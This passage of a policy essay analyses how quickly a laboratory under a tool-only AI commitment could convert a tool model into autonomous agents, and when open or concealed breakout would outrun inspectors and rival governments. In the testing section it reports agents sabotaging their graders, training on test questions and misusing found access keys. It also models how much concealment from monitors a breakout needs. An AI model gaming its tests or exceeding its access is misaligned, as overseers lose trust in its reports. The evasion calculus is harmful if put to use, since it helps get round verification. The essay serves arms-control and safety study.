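| Yes | Yes | 16 | 16, including 3 imposed on defeated powers | Warships, aircraft |
| No | No | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| No | Yes | 5 | 1, without verification | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed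 limits. Civilian spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from anti-satellite weapons. Once they could manoeuvre and dock with satellites, they could also sabotage them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The pattern is striking, but the test is weaker than it looks in the table. Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. For one of the five, motor vehicles, the dataset records no attempt at an agreement, so lack of interest may explain the result equally well. Vaynman and Volpe also rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same, as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and very common in civilian industry. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it, where the Chemical Weapons Convention and its intrusive inspections support the theory.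 The chemical case is an encouraging precedent for AI, since chemical companies accepted inspections after pressing for limits that protected their trade secrets.

### Placing the components

Applying the theory to agent components takes it beyond its intended scope, because Vaynman and Volpe deliberately excluded components and means of production. In their appendix, they roughly classify some of the excluded technologies, and rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. In the table below, distinguishability means how easily permitted uses of AI can be told apart from prohibited ones, rather than civilian uses from military ones. Training environments have two rows because a tool-only commitment would affect short and long tasks differently.

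| Component | Permitted use in a coding assistant | What an agent needs beyond it | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Understanding code and requests | Nothing | Low | High |
| Training in reasoning, coding and tool calls | Producing answers that work | Practice over hundreds of steps | Low | High |
| Short-task environments and graders | Testing answers | Graders that resist cheating, more varied settings | Low | High |
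| Long-task environments | Testing whether the model could become an agent | Enough of them to train on | Low | Low |
| Scaffold | Reading files, running tests | More steps, fewer approvals | Low | High |
| Records of work | Improving answers | Records of tasks lasting hours | Low | High |
| Chips | Training and serving the model | Capacity for practice and many copies | Low | High |
| Engineers | Maintaining all of the above | Experience with long training runs | Low | High |

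Chips have a low rating for distinguishability because an observer who can see a data centre from space still can't tell what it is used for. A scaffold's settings show what it can do at present, but its rating is low because the definition includes conversion speed, and an engineer can change a setting in seconds. Training might merit a higher rating if an inspector had full access to the logs and could see how long the practice tasks were. The rating assumes an inspector without that access, because it would also expose the developer's methods.

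The claim that integration is high is easier to defend, because software companies everywhere use sandboxes and automated tests, and the same language models may serve banks, hospitals and armies. Inspectors who examined the coding assistant's logs would see its customers' private code.

Long-task environments are the exception. AI companies use them widely today, but few products would need them under a tool-only commitment, so inspecting them would reveal less about the rest of the economy. They would then resemble nuclear technology. Its permitted and prohibited uses are also hard to tell apart, but it is confined to a few uses, and governments have accepted intrusive inspections of it. This comparison holds only if the commitment is strict, because long-task environments would remain common if agents were allowed in some industries.

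Inspecting general-purpose equipment can require repeated surprise visits, as it did in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had to decide which factory machines were for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix describes about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. One firm produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Germany had to accept the surprise visits because it had lost the war, but parties to a voluntary treaty could refuse them.

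Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, and suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead of possession. A tool-only commitment partly does this, since it prohibits running autonomous agents but permits most of their components. However, other parties can respond only once the behaviour has begun, which puts them at a disadvantage if the components allow tools to be converted into agents quickly.

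### How the components differ from uranium

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing what enters an enrichment plant with what leaves it, because no uranium disappears during enrichment. This check does not work for software, because copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, take up 758 gigabytes and fit on one portable drive. A laboratory that has trained one agent can also run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a country with enough 60% uranium for one bomb must repeat all the enrichment work for a second.

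There is no "significant quantity" of training environments either. *K2-Horizon* counts 64,000, one for each coding task. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 environment configurations, which together produced 1.2 million attempts. The two counts use different units, and neither indicates how capable the resulting agent would be. An inspector could count a laboratory's environments precisely and still not know how close the laboratory was to having an agent.

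Chips are the closest match to centrifuges. Nobody can copy them, they need electricity, and their number limits how much training a laboratory can do and how many agents it can run. But a centrifuge has one function, and inspectors can sample its product to see how far enrichment has gone. A chip can train an agent or answer customers' questions, and inspectors can't tell from the chip which it has done.

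The nuclear comparison fits worst on public availability, because anyone can download a model that already works as an agent, while enriched uranium is not openly available. The K2-Horizon release includes finished weights for six models, checkpoints from every stage of training, the reinforcement-learning software and the code that generates the agent data. Its developers report that the largest model ranks first or second on most agent and coding tests against four other open models from about the same time.

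*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides a training set of 100,000 examples that raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, an older open model, from 22.8% to 44.8% across seven agent benchmarks. The paper also compares 95 ways of generating tasks. Questions from Super User, a forum where people ask for help with their computers, were among the best sources, especially for Terminal-Bench, and an archive of them would not look suspicious in any laboratory.

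Environments and scaffolds are also easy to obtain. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported that the public had contributed more than 400 environments and evaluations in two months. In October 2025, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face launched OpenEnv, a public collection of environments. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) states that OpenEnv's environments work for both training and deployment. The K2-Horizon team collected some of its training records with Stirrup and forge, two open-source scaffolds that other developers had written.

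The best models and much of the knowledge of how to train them remain private. Raoof and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model with a paper of more than 50 pages that described the training data in two paragraphs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares closed models with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On one long cyber exercise, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A hedging laboratory could therefore get an agent without converting its own tool model. It would convert that model to get a better agent than the public ones, and the value of breakout would depend on how much better that agent was.

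AI can also help build the missing components, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help build more centrifuges. In the K2-Horizon project, AI models wrote the assignments and graders, built the sandboxes and supplied the example solutions. When a model failed a difficult task, the team ran it again with a second model that could see the reference solution and give hints. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%.

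A tool-only commitment would slow this work because many of those models ran as agents. An engineer at a compliant laboratory could still ask the coding assistant for one grader at a time and approve each file. The laboratory could also keep the environments agents built before the commitment took effect, unless its terms required deleting them.

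## How long it takes to turn a tool model into an agent

A laboratory with every component in stock still needs time to turn them into an agent. How much time depends mostly on what its tool model can already do. If the model has practised long tasks and only a setting holds it back, an engineer could convert it in minutes. If its designers tried to keep it from acting at all, conversion might take months. The laboratory has four routes:

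- lifting the limits on a system that can already act;
- adding a scaffold to a model that knows how to use tools;
- retraining a model by reinforcement learning in stockpiled environments;
- starting from a model designed to lack agency, and supplying the agency from outside.

The answer also depends on the end point chosen. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post from September 2026, recommends that a pause on AI development keep every party two to three years from breakout. That period runs until AI could improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack, so it includes much of the payoff time, P. Conversion time, C, ends earlier, when an agent can do hours of useful work by itself.

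### Lifting limits

If the model behind the coding assistant from the earlier example could keep working for hours, an engineer would only have to raise its five-minute limit, widen its permissions, remove the approval step and restart the software. Rollout would also be quick, since Cursor already updates its models often.

Restoring an old agent is a special case of this route. A laboratory that ran agents before the commitment took effect might have kept their weights. A ten-gigabit connection can copy weights as large as those of the largest K2-Horizon model in about ten minutes. Engineers would need a few more hours to load the weights onto chips and start the old scaffold. They would also know how the agent behaves, because it had worked for customers. A retained agent is the fastest one to get, but it would lose value every year because the laboratory's tool models would keep improving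 during the ban.

Removing a limit helps only if the model can use the extra room. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company trained with a team called Agentica. Letting the agent use up to 128,000 tokens of text per task, instead of 32,000, raised its score by at most two percentage points. A model trained only on five-minute tasks might likewise make little use of eight hours. However, DeepSWE is a fairly small model from 2025, and many of its test problems may not have needed more than 32,000 tokens.

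### Adding a scaffold

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a scaffold for running the model as an agent. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, probably because GPT-4 had received little training for this kind of work.

Later models need very little help from a scaffold. The project page *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* describes a deliberately simple coding agent whose core is about 100 lines of code. The agent solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by human reviewers. The SWE-bench team uses the same agent to compare language models, giving them only a command line and a simple loop. An experienced engineer could write such a loop in an afternoon.

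These results come from models already trained for agent work, so they are weak evidence about models that have only answered questions. Less specialised models score much lower. Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose open model that became DeepSWE, solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified before its agent training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started with a 72-billion-parameter model that solved 11% and trained it to solve 39%. These scores are below 74% partly because the models are weaker, not only because they lacked practice at agent work.

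*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tests more directly whether instructions can replace practice. Its developers had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, and they wrote prompts asking the model to do both at once. The model managed this only occasionally and not very robustly, but its successes provided a starting point for reinforcement learning. A tool model that has learned reasoning and tool calling separately would probably start in a similar position.

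The quality of the scaffold also matters. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one H100 chip to improve a small language model. One OpenAI model scored about 20% with the company's own scaffold but 7.7% with an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with either. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that a specialised research scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on the same test from 34.1% to 44.7%. A good scaffold can take months to develop, but a tool-only laboratory could do most of that work before the decision to turn its model into an agent.

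### Retraining in stockpiled environments

If the model lacks practice, the laboratory has to train it. DeepSWE, the best-documented public case, trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 repair tasks from real software projects. At each training step, the model attempted 64 tasks eight times each, in 512 separate sandboxes. An attempt scored one if the repaired program passed a selection of tests within five minutes, and zero otherwise. Training took 200 steps over six days on 64 H100 chips, and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%. The score was 59% when the model made sixteen attempts at each problem and a checking system chose the best.

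Six days on 64 chips is about 9,200 chip-hours. Rank and colleagues assume an H100 rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the final run would cost $23,000 to $28,000. That price would stop few organizations from converting a model of this size.

Newer training runs on small models have taken similar or shorter times. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a 14-billion-parameter coding agent in six to eight days on 64 older chips. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used 168 to 401 chip-hours per run, or 21 to 50 hours on eight chips. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter tool-using agent in about 30 chip-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a 660-billion-parameter model to reason before answering. An experimental version took 198 hours on 512 chips, and the final version took another 80 hours. This training did not teach the model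 to act, so it shows only that reinforcement learning on a very large model can take less than two weeks.

| Training run | Model size | Chips | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EnvFactory* | 4 billion | 8 | About 4 hours | Tool-using agent |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 9 billion | 8 AMD MI355X | 21 to 50 hours | Coding agent, up to 80 tool calls per task |
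| *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* | 14 billion | 64 A100 | 6 to 8 days | Coding agent, tested on up to 50 steps |
| Together AI's DeepSWE | 32 billion | 64 H100 | 6 days | Coding agent, from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 660 billion | 512 H800 | 198 hours, then 80 hours | Better reasoning, not an agent |

These durations cover only the runs that worked. Before DeepSWE succeeded, its developers tried starting from models that imitated Claude's recorded work, and saw no improvement after 100 steps. They also tried two other sets of environments and a version of the model that did not reason before acting, with little success. At one point, thousands of sandboxes crashed the software that managed them. The DeepSeek-R1 team first experimented on a smaller model, and *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports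 that preliminary and discarded runs added about 30% to the compute used for its published experiments. A laboratory attempting its first conversion should expect some failed runs, each of which could take days.

A stock of environments may also need work before training can begin. When every score is zero or one, the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. One of the environment sets that failed for DeepSWE contained too many tasks the model never solved. DeepSeek's developers kept a generated task only if their model solved it at least once in a hundred attempts, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes checking each task for difficulty as well as correctness. A stock that suits this year's tool model may be too easy for next year's, so the laboratory would have to keep re-sorting it.

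Imitating recorded agent work is usually faster than reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't have to carry out each task while it trains. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a large collection of coding sessions whose results had passed tests, and reached 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, which started from the same model, needed sixteen attempts per problem to do about as well. The failed DeepSWE experiments suggest that imitation can leave a model hard to improve further, but those experiments used different recordings.

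None of these models was close to the best of its time. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better guide to how long it takes to build an agent that can compete with the leading ones. Its developers trained it on about 85,000 agent tasks, and their budget for reinforcement learning exceeded 10% of the cost of the model's original training. If the original training took sixty days, reinforcement learning would have taken at least six more on the same chips, and probably longer, since chips are often idle while sandboxes run. The resulting model solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified. It could also handle tools and environments that were not in its training, which matters to a laboratory whose stockpile covers only some of the work it wants done.

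AI agents can now do some of this training themselves. In experiments by Rank and colleagues, the best agent raised four small models' average score on one narrow skill, writing correct tool calls, from 1.5% to 75.9% within ten hours on one chip. But across seven very different tests it reached only 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions, which took far more computing power to train.

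That gap is closing. Under the same ten-hour limit, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, and by August the leading system had reached 44.7%. Clark reports that with more than 4,000 chip-hours, the leading system scored 51.6% on a larger version of the test and beat the official release of one small model. A tool-only laboratory would have no such agents when it began to convert, but once it had a crude one, perhaps by lifting limits, it could use that agent to help train the next.

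### The critical path

Conversion involves several stages, some of which can overlap. The time it takes is the length of the longest chain of stages that must follow one another, which engineers call the critical path:

C = orders + longest preparation + training + testing + rollout

"Orders" is the time the director's decision takes to reach the people who carry it out. Preparation includes freeing chips from other work, starting the sandboxes and checking the graders. Different teams can do these tasks at the same time, so preparation takes only as long as the slowest task.

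For reinforcement learning, a simple model of the training time is

training = n × (a + w/k)

where n is the number of training steps, a is the length of the longest attempt in each step, w is the time that the remaining work would take on the original chips, and k is how many times more chips the laboratory uses. Extra chips shorten w because they can share out attempts and calculations. They do little to shorten a, because an attempt is a sequence of actions, and the model must see the result of one command before it can choose the next. The n steps must also follow one another, since each begins with the weights that the previous step produced.

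DeepSWE trained for 200 steps in six days, or about 43 minutes per step. Its developers let each attempt run for up to 20 minutes. If the longest attempt in every step took the full 20 minutes, and the other 23 minutes of work could have been split across more chips, then twenty times as many chips would have cut each step to just over 21 minutes and the run to nearly three days.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train its model on four-hour tasks, like the longest in the K2-Horizon project. The model needs 100 steps, each taking eight hours on the laboratory's ordinary cluster. Extra chips could share the work done in four of those hours. Suppose also that everything outside training takes six days: half a day for orders, two days for the slowest preparation, three days for testing and half a day for rollout.

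| Practice tasks | Chips | Time per step | Steps | Training | Whole conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Ordinary cluster | 43 minutes | 200 | 6.0 days | 12.0 days |
| Up to 20 minutes | Twenty times as many | 21 minutes | 200 | 2.9 days | 8.9 days |
| Up to 4 hours | Ordinary cluster | 8 hours | 100 | 33.3 days | 39.3 days |
| Up to 4 hours | Twenty times as many | 4.2 hours | 100 | 17.5 days | 23.5 days |

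Using twenty times as many chips shortens the whole conversion by about a quarter for short tasks and two fifths for long ones. Waiting for the longest attempt to finish limits the speedup, just as the human share does in Gwern's argument.

The one-week estimate holds in one version of this example, where the laboratory uses short tasks and twenty times the chips, and has finished every preparation before the decision. It would then need 6.9 days, which leaves no time in the week for a failed run. Its agent would have practised no task longer than 20 minutes.

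A single training step can take hours. *SPROUT* (2026) trained a coding agent with 27 billion parameters and reports that an improved method cut the time per step from 3.77 hours to 2.28. At those rates, the improvement raises the number of steps that fit in a week from about 44 to about 73.

Laboratories can work around the limit. They can start the next step before the slowest attempts have finished and use those attempts later, but these then come from an older version of the model, which can make training unstable. DeepSeek's developers reduced this problem by ignoring failed attempts that had become too unlike what the current model would do. Laboratories can also use spare chips to make more attempts per step, which may reduce the number of steps needed, or train the model mainly on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over to long ones.

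### Reliability over long tasks

The most serious doubt about converting a tool model into an agent within days is whether its skill on short tasks carries over to long ones. Suppose a task takes 300 actions, one uncorrected mistake ruins it, and the model gets each action right 99% of the time. The model would finish only 5% of such tasks. At 99.9%, it would finish 74%. A model can therefore do very well in five-minute sessions and still fail most tasks that take a day.

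Training can make a model better at some agent tasks and worse at others. *SPROUT* compares its method with the usual form of reinforcement learning, using the same tasks and starting model. According to its figures, the usual form raised the model's score on one coding benchmark from 62.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it from 37.2% to about 34% on another and from 49.4% to about 39% on Terminal-Bench. SPROUT's method improved all three scores, though one by only 3.5 points. A laboratory that followed a standard recipe for a week could therefore end up with a model that was better at its practice tasks but worse at other agent work.

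A method that helps with easier problems can also fail to help with harder ones. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle* reports that extra training on code raised an agent's success rate by 9.1 points on repairs involving several functions in one file. On repairs across several files, the agent solved about 11% with or without the extra training.

The calculation with 300 actions is too pessimistic in one respect, because capable agents notice mistakes and recover. Rank and colleagues reproduce the log of a session in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a small model to write code. Its first training run was far too large and hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the number of examples to a tenth, tried again, fixed an unrelated software error and ran one more round. After 104 turns and more than nine hours, the small model's score had risen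 from zero to 37.3%.

Sometimes a better scaffold is enough to turn a tool model into an agent. On a test of web research, DeepSeek-V3.2 filled its context window in over a fifth of cases. Adding a program to manage the context raised its score from 51.4% to 67.6% without retraining.

This evidence resolves the doubt only for models that have had agent training. No one has published a measurement of how long a strong model that has practised only short tasks takes to become dependable over several hours. The leading models of late 2026 do work for hours, but their developers needed many months of training and product releases to get there. A laboratory starting from a better tool model might need less time. Until someone measures it, weeks are a safer assumption than days, unless the model has already practised long tasks, for example in four-hour environments that its laboratory justified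 as safety tests.

### Testing an untried agent

A newly converted agent may be competent and still do the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that an agent with free use of a command line will try dangerous commands and may "win" by sabotaging the tests that score it. It recommends filtering the commands the agent may run. In the experiments by Rank and colleagues, some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training their own, or made unauthorized use of access keys they had found. DeepSWE's developers worried that an agent might solve a problem early and then alter random files.

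Testing has a minimum duration for the same reason as training. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt a thousand eight-hour tasks at once, but the results still take eight hours. If the engineers run three rounds and spend a day on repairs after each of the first two, testing takes three days. If a fault requires retraining, they have to return to an earlier stage.

A government in a hurry could skip most of this testing. It might accept an agent that fails half the time, as a state might settle for a crude bomb, particularly for work where a failed attempt does little harm and a program can check the result. Much software and mathematical work is like this. For an agent with access to weapons or power grids, a sensible director would want far more than three days of tests. Testing therefore sets a minimum conversion time for some uses but barely affects others.

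### Converting a model built to lack agency

Everything so far assumes an ordinary language model. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to predict human text has no goals as a predictor, but developers can easily turn it into an agent by giving it goals through a scaffold, instruction or reinforcement learning. Since the text comes from people pursuing goals, the model can imitate an agent once the context supplies a goal.

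Their own design, the Scientist AI mentioned earlier, is meant to be different. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" enters only as something a particular person wrote. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, and it keeps no memory between questions. Before releasing an answer, surrounding software has the Predictor estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

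Most of these protections would not stop the system's owner. The harm check is ordinary software that the owner can delete, and a scaffold can store the memory that the Predictor lacks. The rule against rewarding consequences applies to LawZero's own training, and another laboratory could train the finished weights differently. Only the effect of the unusual data is in the weights, and it probably means that the Predictor would not start behaving like an agent just because somebody gave it a goal.

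A tool model's owner could turn it into an agent by connecting it to a version of Tallinn's master program. Before each step, the program might query the model for the probability that each of twenty possible actions would lead to the goal. A task of 300 actions would need 6,000 answers, a small load for a data centre. A critic of Bengio and colleagues on the forum LessWrong gave the example of a program that grades chess moves, which becomes a player when somebody uses its grades to choose moves.

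This method would be easy to build but might work badly. In a long task, a single good action may raise the chance of final success by a tenth of a percentage point, and the Predictor's errors could easily be larger. Dividing the task into smaller goals would help. So would asking the Predictor what an expert would do in the current situation. Fornasiere and colleagues want to stop public users from asking this, since the answer could amount to instructions, but an owner with full access could ask it at every step and get an agent that copies the predicted expert.

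LawZero does not claim that its design prevents any of this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves, under certain assumptions, a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The guarantees cover harmful tendencies that arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around it. LawZero even expects some agency, which its design places in scaffolding code that people can inspect. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues had warned that asking the system for plans of action could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking.

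Nobody can yet time the conversion, because the system is unfinished. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't give a complete algorithm. Building a rough agent around a finished Predictor might take days or weeks. Retraining the weights to produce an agent that competes with ordinary ones could take months, since engineers would have to teach a model that outputs probabilities to choose and carry out actions. It could also be quicker, because the full system has a second component that already writes hypotheses and arguments. Scientist AI might lengthen conversion time considerably, but nobody has measured this yet.

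### Estimates and a timed trial

The estimates below assume that the laboratory already has its chips, environments and scaffold ready when it decides to turn the model into an agent. They are judgements based on the cases above. The figures for dependable agents are based on much less evidence than those for rough ones.

| Route | Rough agent | Agent dependable over several hours | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
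| Restoring retained agent weights | Hours | Hours to 2 days, at the agent's old level | High |
| Lifting limits | Minutes to hours | 1 to 4 days, if the model has practised long tasks | High for rough, medium for dependable |
| Adding a scaffold | Hours to 1 day | 3 to 10 days, on the same condition | Medium |
| Retraining in stockpiled environments | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 weeks to 3 months | Medium for rough, low for dependable |
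| Starting from Scientist AI | Days to weeks | Months, if it works at all | Very low |

Developers can turn a tool model into an agent in days if it already has the necessary skill, but it takes longer if the model has to learn that skill. A laboratory committed to tool-only AI might not know which case applies to its own model, because the commitment would stop it from running the model long enough to find out.

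A timed trial could settle much of this. PostTrainBench supplies a template, with a fixed starting model, a fixed budget, a clock and a test held out from training. The organisers would need two versions of one strong model, one trained only on tasks that take under five minutes and the other also trained on long tasks of the sort a laboratory might call safety tests. An engineering team would receive one of the versions and all the permitted components, and the clock would start when the organisers gave the order to convert it into an agent.

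Outside examiners would hold a secret set of tasks lasting thirty minutes, two hours and eight hours. They would also test a comparison agent that another team had trained without restrictions from the same base model. Conversion would be complete when the new agent achieved, say, 80% of the comparison agent's success rate on the eight-hour tasks. Failed runs and repairs would count towards the conversion time, because published training times look short when they leave these out.

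The organisers should run the trial several times with different teams, because results from a single run can mislead. In PostTrainBench, the best agent's scores on tool calls alone varied by about 18 points between runs. The organisers should also repeat the trial with twenty times the chips, which would save well under half the time if the critical-path formula is right. All the work would have to take place in sandboxes with no internet connection and a filter on commands, because a successful trial would produce an untested agent.

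For the same reason, the trial would be easier to hold before a tool-only commitment took effect than after. At the prices above, a version with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost tens of thousands of dollars per training run. That would be a cheap way to test the formula, but measuring the conversion time for a leading model would require a trial with a leading model, which only a few laboratories could provide.

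## Whether open preparation makes concealment unnecessary

The laboratory's director would need more than a reliable figure for conversion time to decide whether to hide anything. Open preparation removes most of the need for secrecy before the decision to convert, because inspectors can count the chips and read the scaffold's code without finding a violation. After that decision, the agents still have to run long enough to produce an advantage, and other governments may stop them first.

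### What each route has to hide

A party to a tool-only commitment could get autonomous agents through a sneak-out, an open breakout or a covert programme. In a covert programme, the party builds everything in secret, starting with the data centre. In a sneak-out or an open breakout, it starts from components that the commitment permits, so it has much less to hide.

| | Covert programme | Sneak-out | Open breakout |
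|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | A data centre with its power and cooling | A change of use at a known site | Nothing |
| Purchases | Thousands of chips | Little, since the stock is already there | Nothing |
| Staff | Everyone involved, for years | The conversion team, for weeks or months | The few people who know the plan, until the order |
| Training runs | All of them, including the base model's | The conversion runs | Any rehearsals before the order |
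| Plans | The whole programme | The conversion plan | The conversion plan, until the order |
| Intent | From the start until the agents pay off | From the decision until the agents pay off | The date of the decision, until the order |

Training the base model is probably the hardest activity to hide, since it takes a large cluster and, as Daley notes, can leave evidence before the model is finished. A hedging laboratory does this training legally and may announce it. The remaining work takes between a few minutes and three months, by the earlier estimates for ordinary language models, and it happens in a building that inspectors already know about.

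Secrecy also slows the work, though Levite and Dalton think it would be extremely difficult to estimate rigorously how much time it adds to a nuclear programme. A small laboratory team hiding a conversion from its colleagues could not take over the whole cluster or ask the best engineer for help, whereas an open breakout could use every chip and every engineer from the start.

Even a state that displays its capabilities keeps some things secret. According to Levite and Dalton, a threshold strategy must include both covert and overt plans. Some of these plans protect the capability against sabotage and pressure, and others preserve the option of building a weapon. The same state might invite inspections and then cite them as proof that it reached the threshold legitimately.

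### When a dash can succeed in the open

An open breakout succeeds if

C + P < D + R

The left side is the time from the decision to convert until the agents have produced the advantage, and the right side is the time from that decision until other parties' action takes effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory takes 5 days to convert its tool AI into agents and the agents take another 30 to produce the advantage. Other governments detect the dash after 2 days and take another 60 to respond. The agents produce the advantage on day 35 and the response takes effect on day 62, so the dash succeeds with 27 days to spare even if the laboratory hides nothing. If the governments could respond in 14 days, their action would take effect on day 16, 19 days before the agents produced the advantage, and the dash would fail. To succeed, the laboratory would have to delay detection by more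 than 19 days, until after day 21.

The net benefit of concealment is the delay it adds to detection minus the time that secrecy adds to the work. If hiding the conversion delayed detection by 25 days but slowed the engineers and the agents by 10 days, the net gain would be 15 days, which would still be too little for the dash to succeed.

The same inequality gives the length of time for which the secret must last:

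D > C + P − R

When the response takes longer than conversion and payoff together, the right side is negative, so the director could announce the decision publicly and still succeed. The next table keeps conversion at 5 days and detection at 2, and varies the payoff time.

| Payoff time | If the response takes 60 days | If the response takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Succeeds by 50 days | Succeeds by 4 days |
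| 30 days | Succeeds by 27 days | Fails by 19 days; the secret must last more than 21 |
| 90 days | Fails by 33 days; the secret must last more than 35 | Fails by 79 days; the secret must last more than 81 |
| 365 days | Fails by 308 days; the secret must last more than 310 | Fails by 354 days; the secret must last more than 356 |

Faster conversion helps little when the payoff takes a long time. Even with instantaneous conversion, a dash with a 90-day payoff would fail by 28 days against a 60-day response that takes effect on day 62. A slow converter may not need concealment if its payoff is quick enough. With a conversion time of 40 days and a payoff time of 7, the agents would produce the advantage on day 47, 15 days before the response.

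A short conversion time alone therefore does not make concealment unnecessary. A laboratory that converts its tool-only AI into agents in five days instead of forty gains 35 days, which is a lot if the agents need a month to achieve its goal and very little if they need a year. The time they need depends on the goal. Finding flaws in a rival's software might take agents days, while transforming an economy would take them years.

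A director would also have to decide without knowing the response time, so concealment is partly insurance against rivals who respond faster than expected. Suppose any response time between 14 and 60 days seems equally likely, and payoff takes 30 days. The open dash succeeds if the response takes more than 33 days, which has a probability of 59%. Delaying detection by another 10 days would raise the probability to 80%. The delay would make no difference if the director knew that the response would take exactly 60 days, because the dash would succeed anyway, or exactly 14, because it would still fail.

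The inequality treats the advantage as arriving all at once, but agents would probably produce results gradually, so a late response could still deny the party some of them. It also assumes that the response works, but other governments might shut down the agents and still be unable to recover copied weights or erase knowledge of a discovery. Daley warns that if monitoring finds a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Governments might also learn of the conversion and do nothing, in which case R has no limit and the party can take as long as it likes.

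### Japan's convertible ships

Between the world wars, Japan's navy built ships that complied with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 but that it could later convert into aircraft carriers, which the treaty limited. Japan was allowed 81,000 tons of carriers, against 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States. The treaty's drafters foresaw that a country might prepare civilian ships for war. Article XIV, in the text printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships to turn them into warships, except for stiffening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches.

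The London treaty of 1930, or *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, exempted naval support ships from its tonnage limits if they met certain conditions, including a design speed of no more than 20 knots, no more than four guns larger than three inches, and no more than three aircraft in operation. Japan's *Taigei* was a submarine tender, a ship that supplies submarines away from port. An American recognition manual, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Submarine Tenders* (1943), lists it with a speed of 20 knots, four five-inch guns and three aircraft, the maximum in each case.

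Yokosuka Naval Arsenal began building the tender *Taigei* in April 1933, with conversion to a carrier already in mind. Two more tenders followed, *Tsurugizaki* in December 1934 and *Takasaki* in June 1935, both designed so that they could be converted to either light carriers or oil tankers. Less than four weeks after work began on *Tsurugizaki*, Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaties at the end of 1936.

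Once Article XIV no longer applied to Japan, the navy could prepare ocean liners too. It paid 60% of the building costs of two fast passenger ships ordered in late 1938, *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*. The design included a stronger main deck, more height between decks, tanks for aviation fuel and a layout that would make aircraft lifts easier to install. The shipping line wanted a top speed of 24 knots to save fuel, but the navy wanted at least 25.5, so they agreed to run the engines at no more than 80% of full power in peacetime. This limit, like the coding assistant's five-minute limit, restricted a capability that was already installed.

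| Original ship | Carrier | Conversion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takasaki*, unfinished tender | *Zuihō* | January to December 1940 | About a year |
| *Tsurugizaki*, tender | *Shōhō* | January 1941 to January 1942 | About a year |
| *Kashiwara Maru*, unfinished liner | *Jun'yō* | February 1941 to May 1942 | 15 months |
| *Izumo Maru*, unfinished liner | *Hiyō* | February 1941 to July 1942 | Nearly 18 months |
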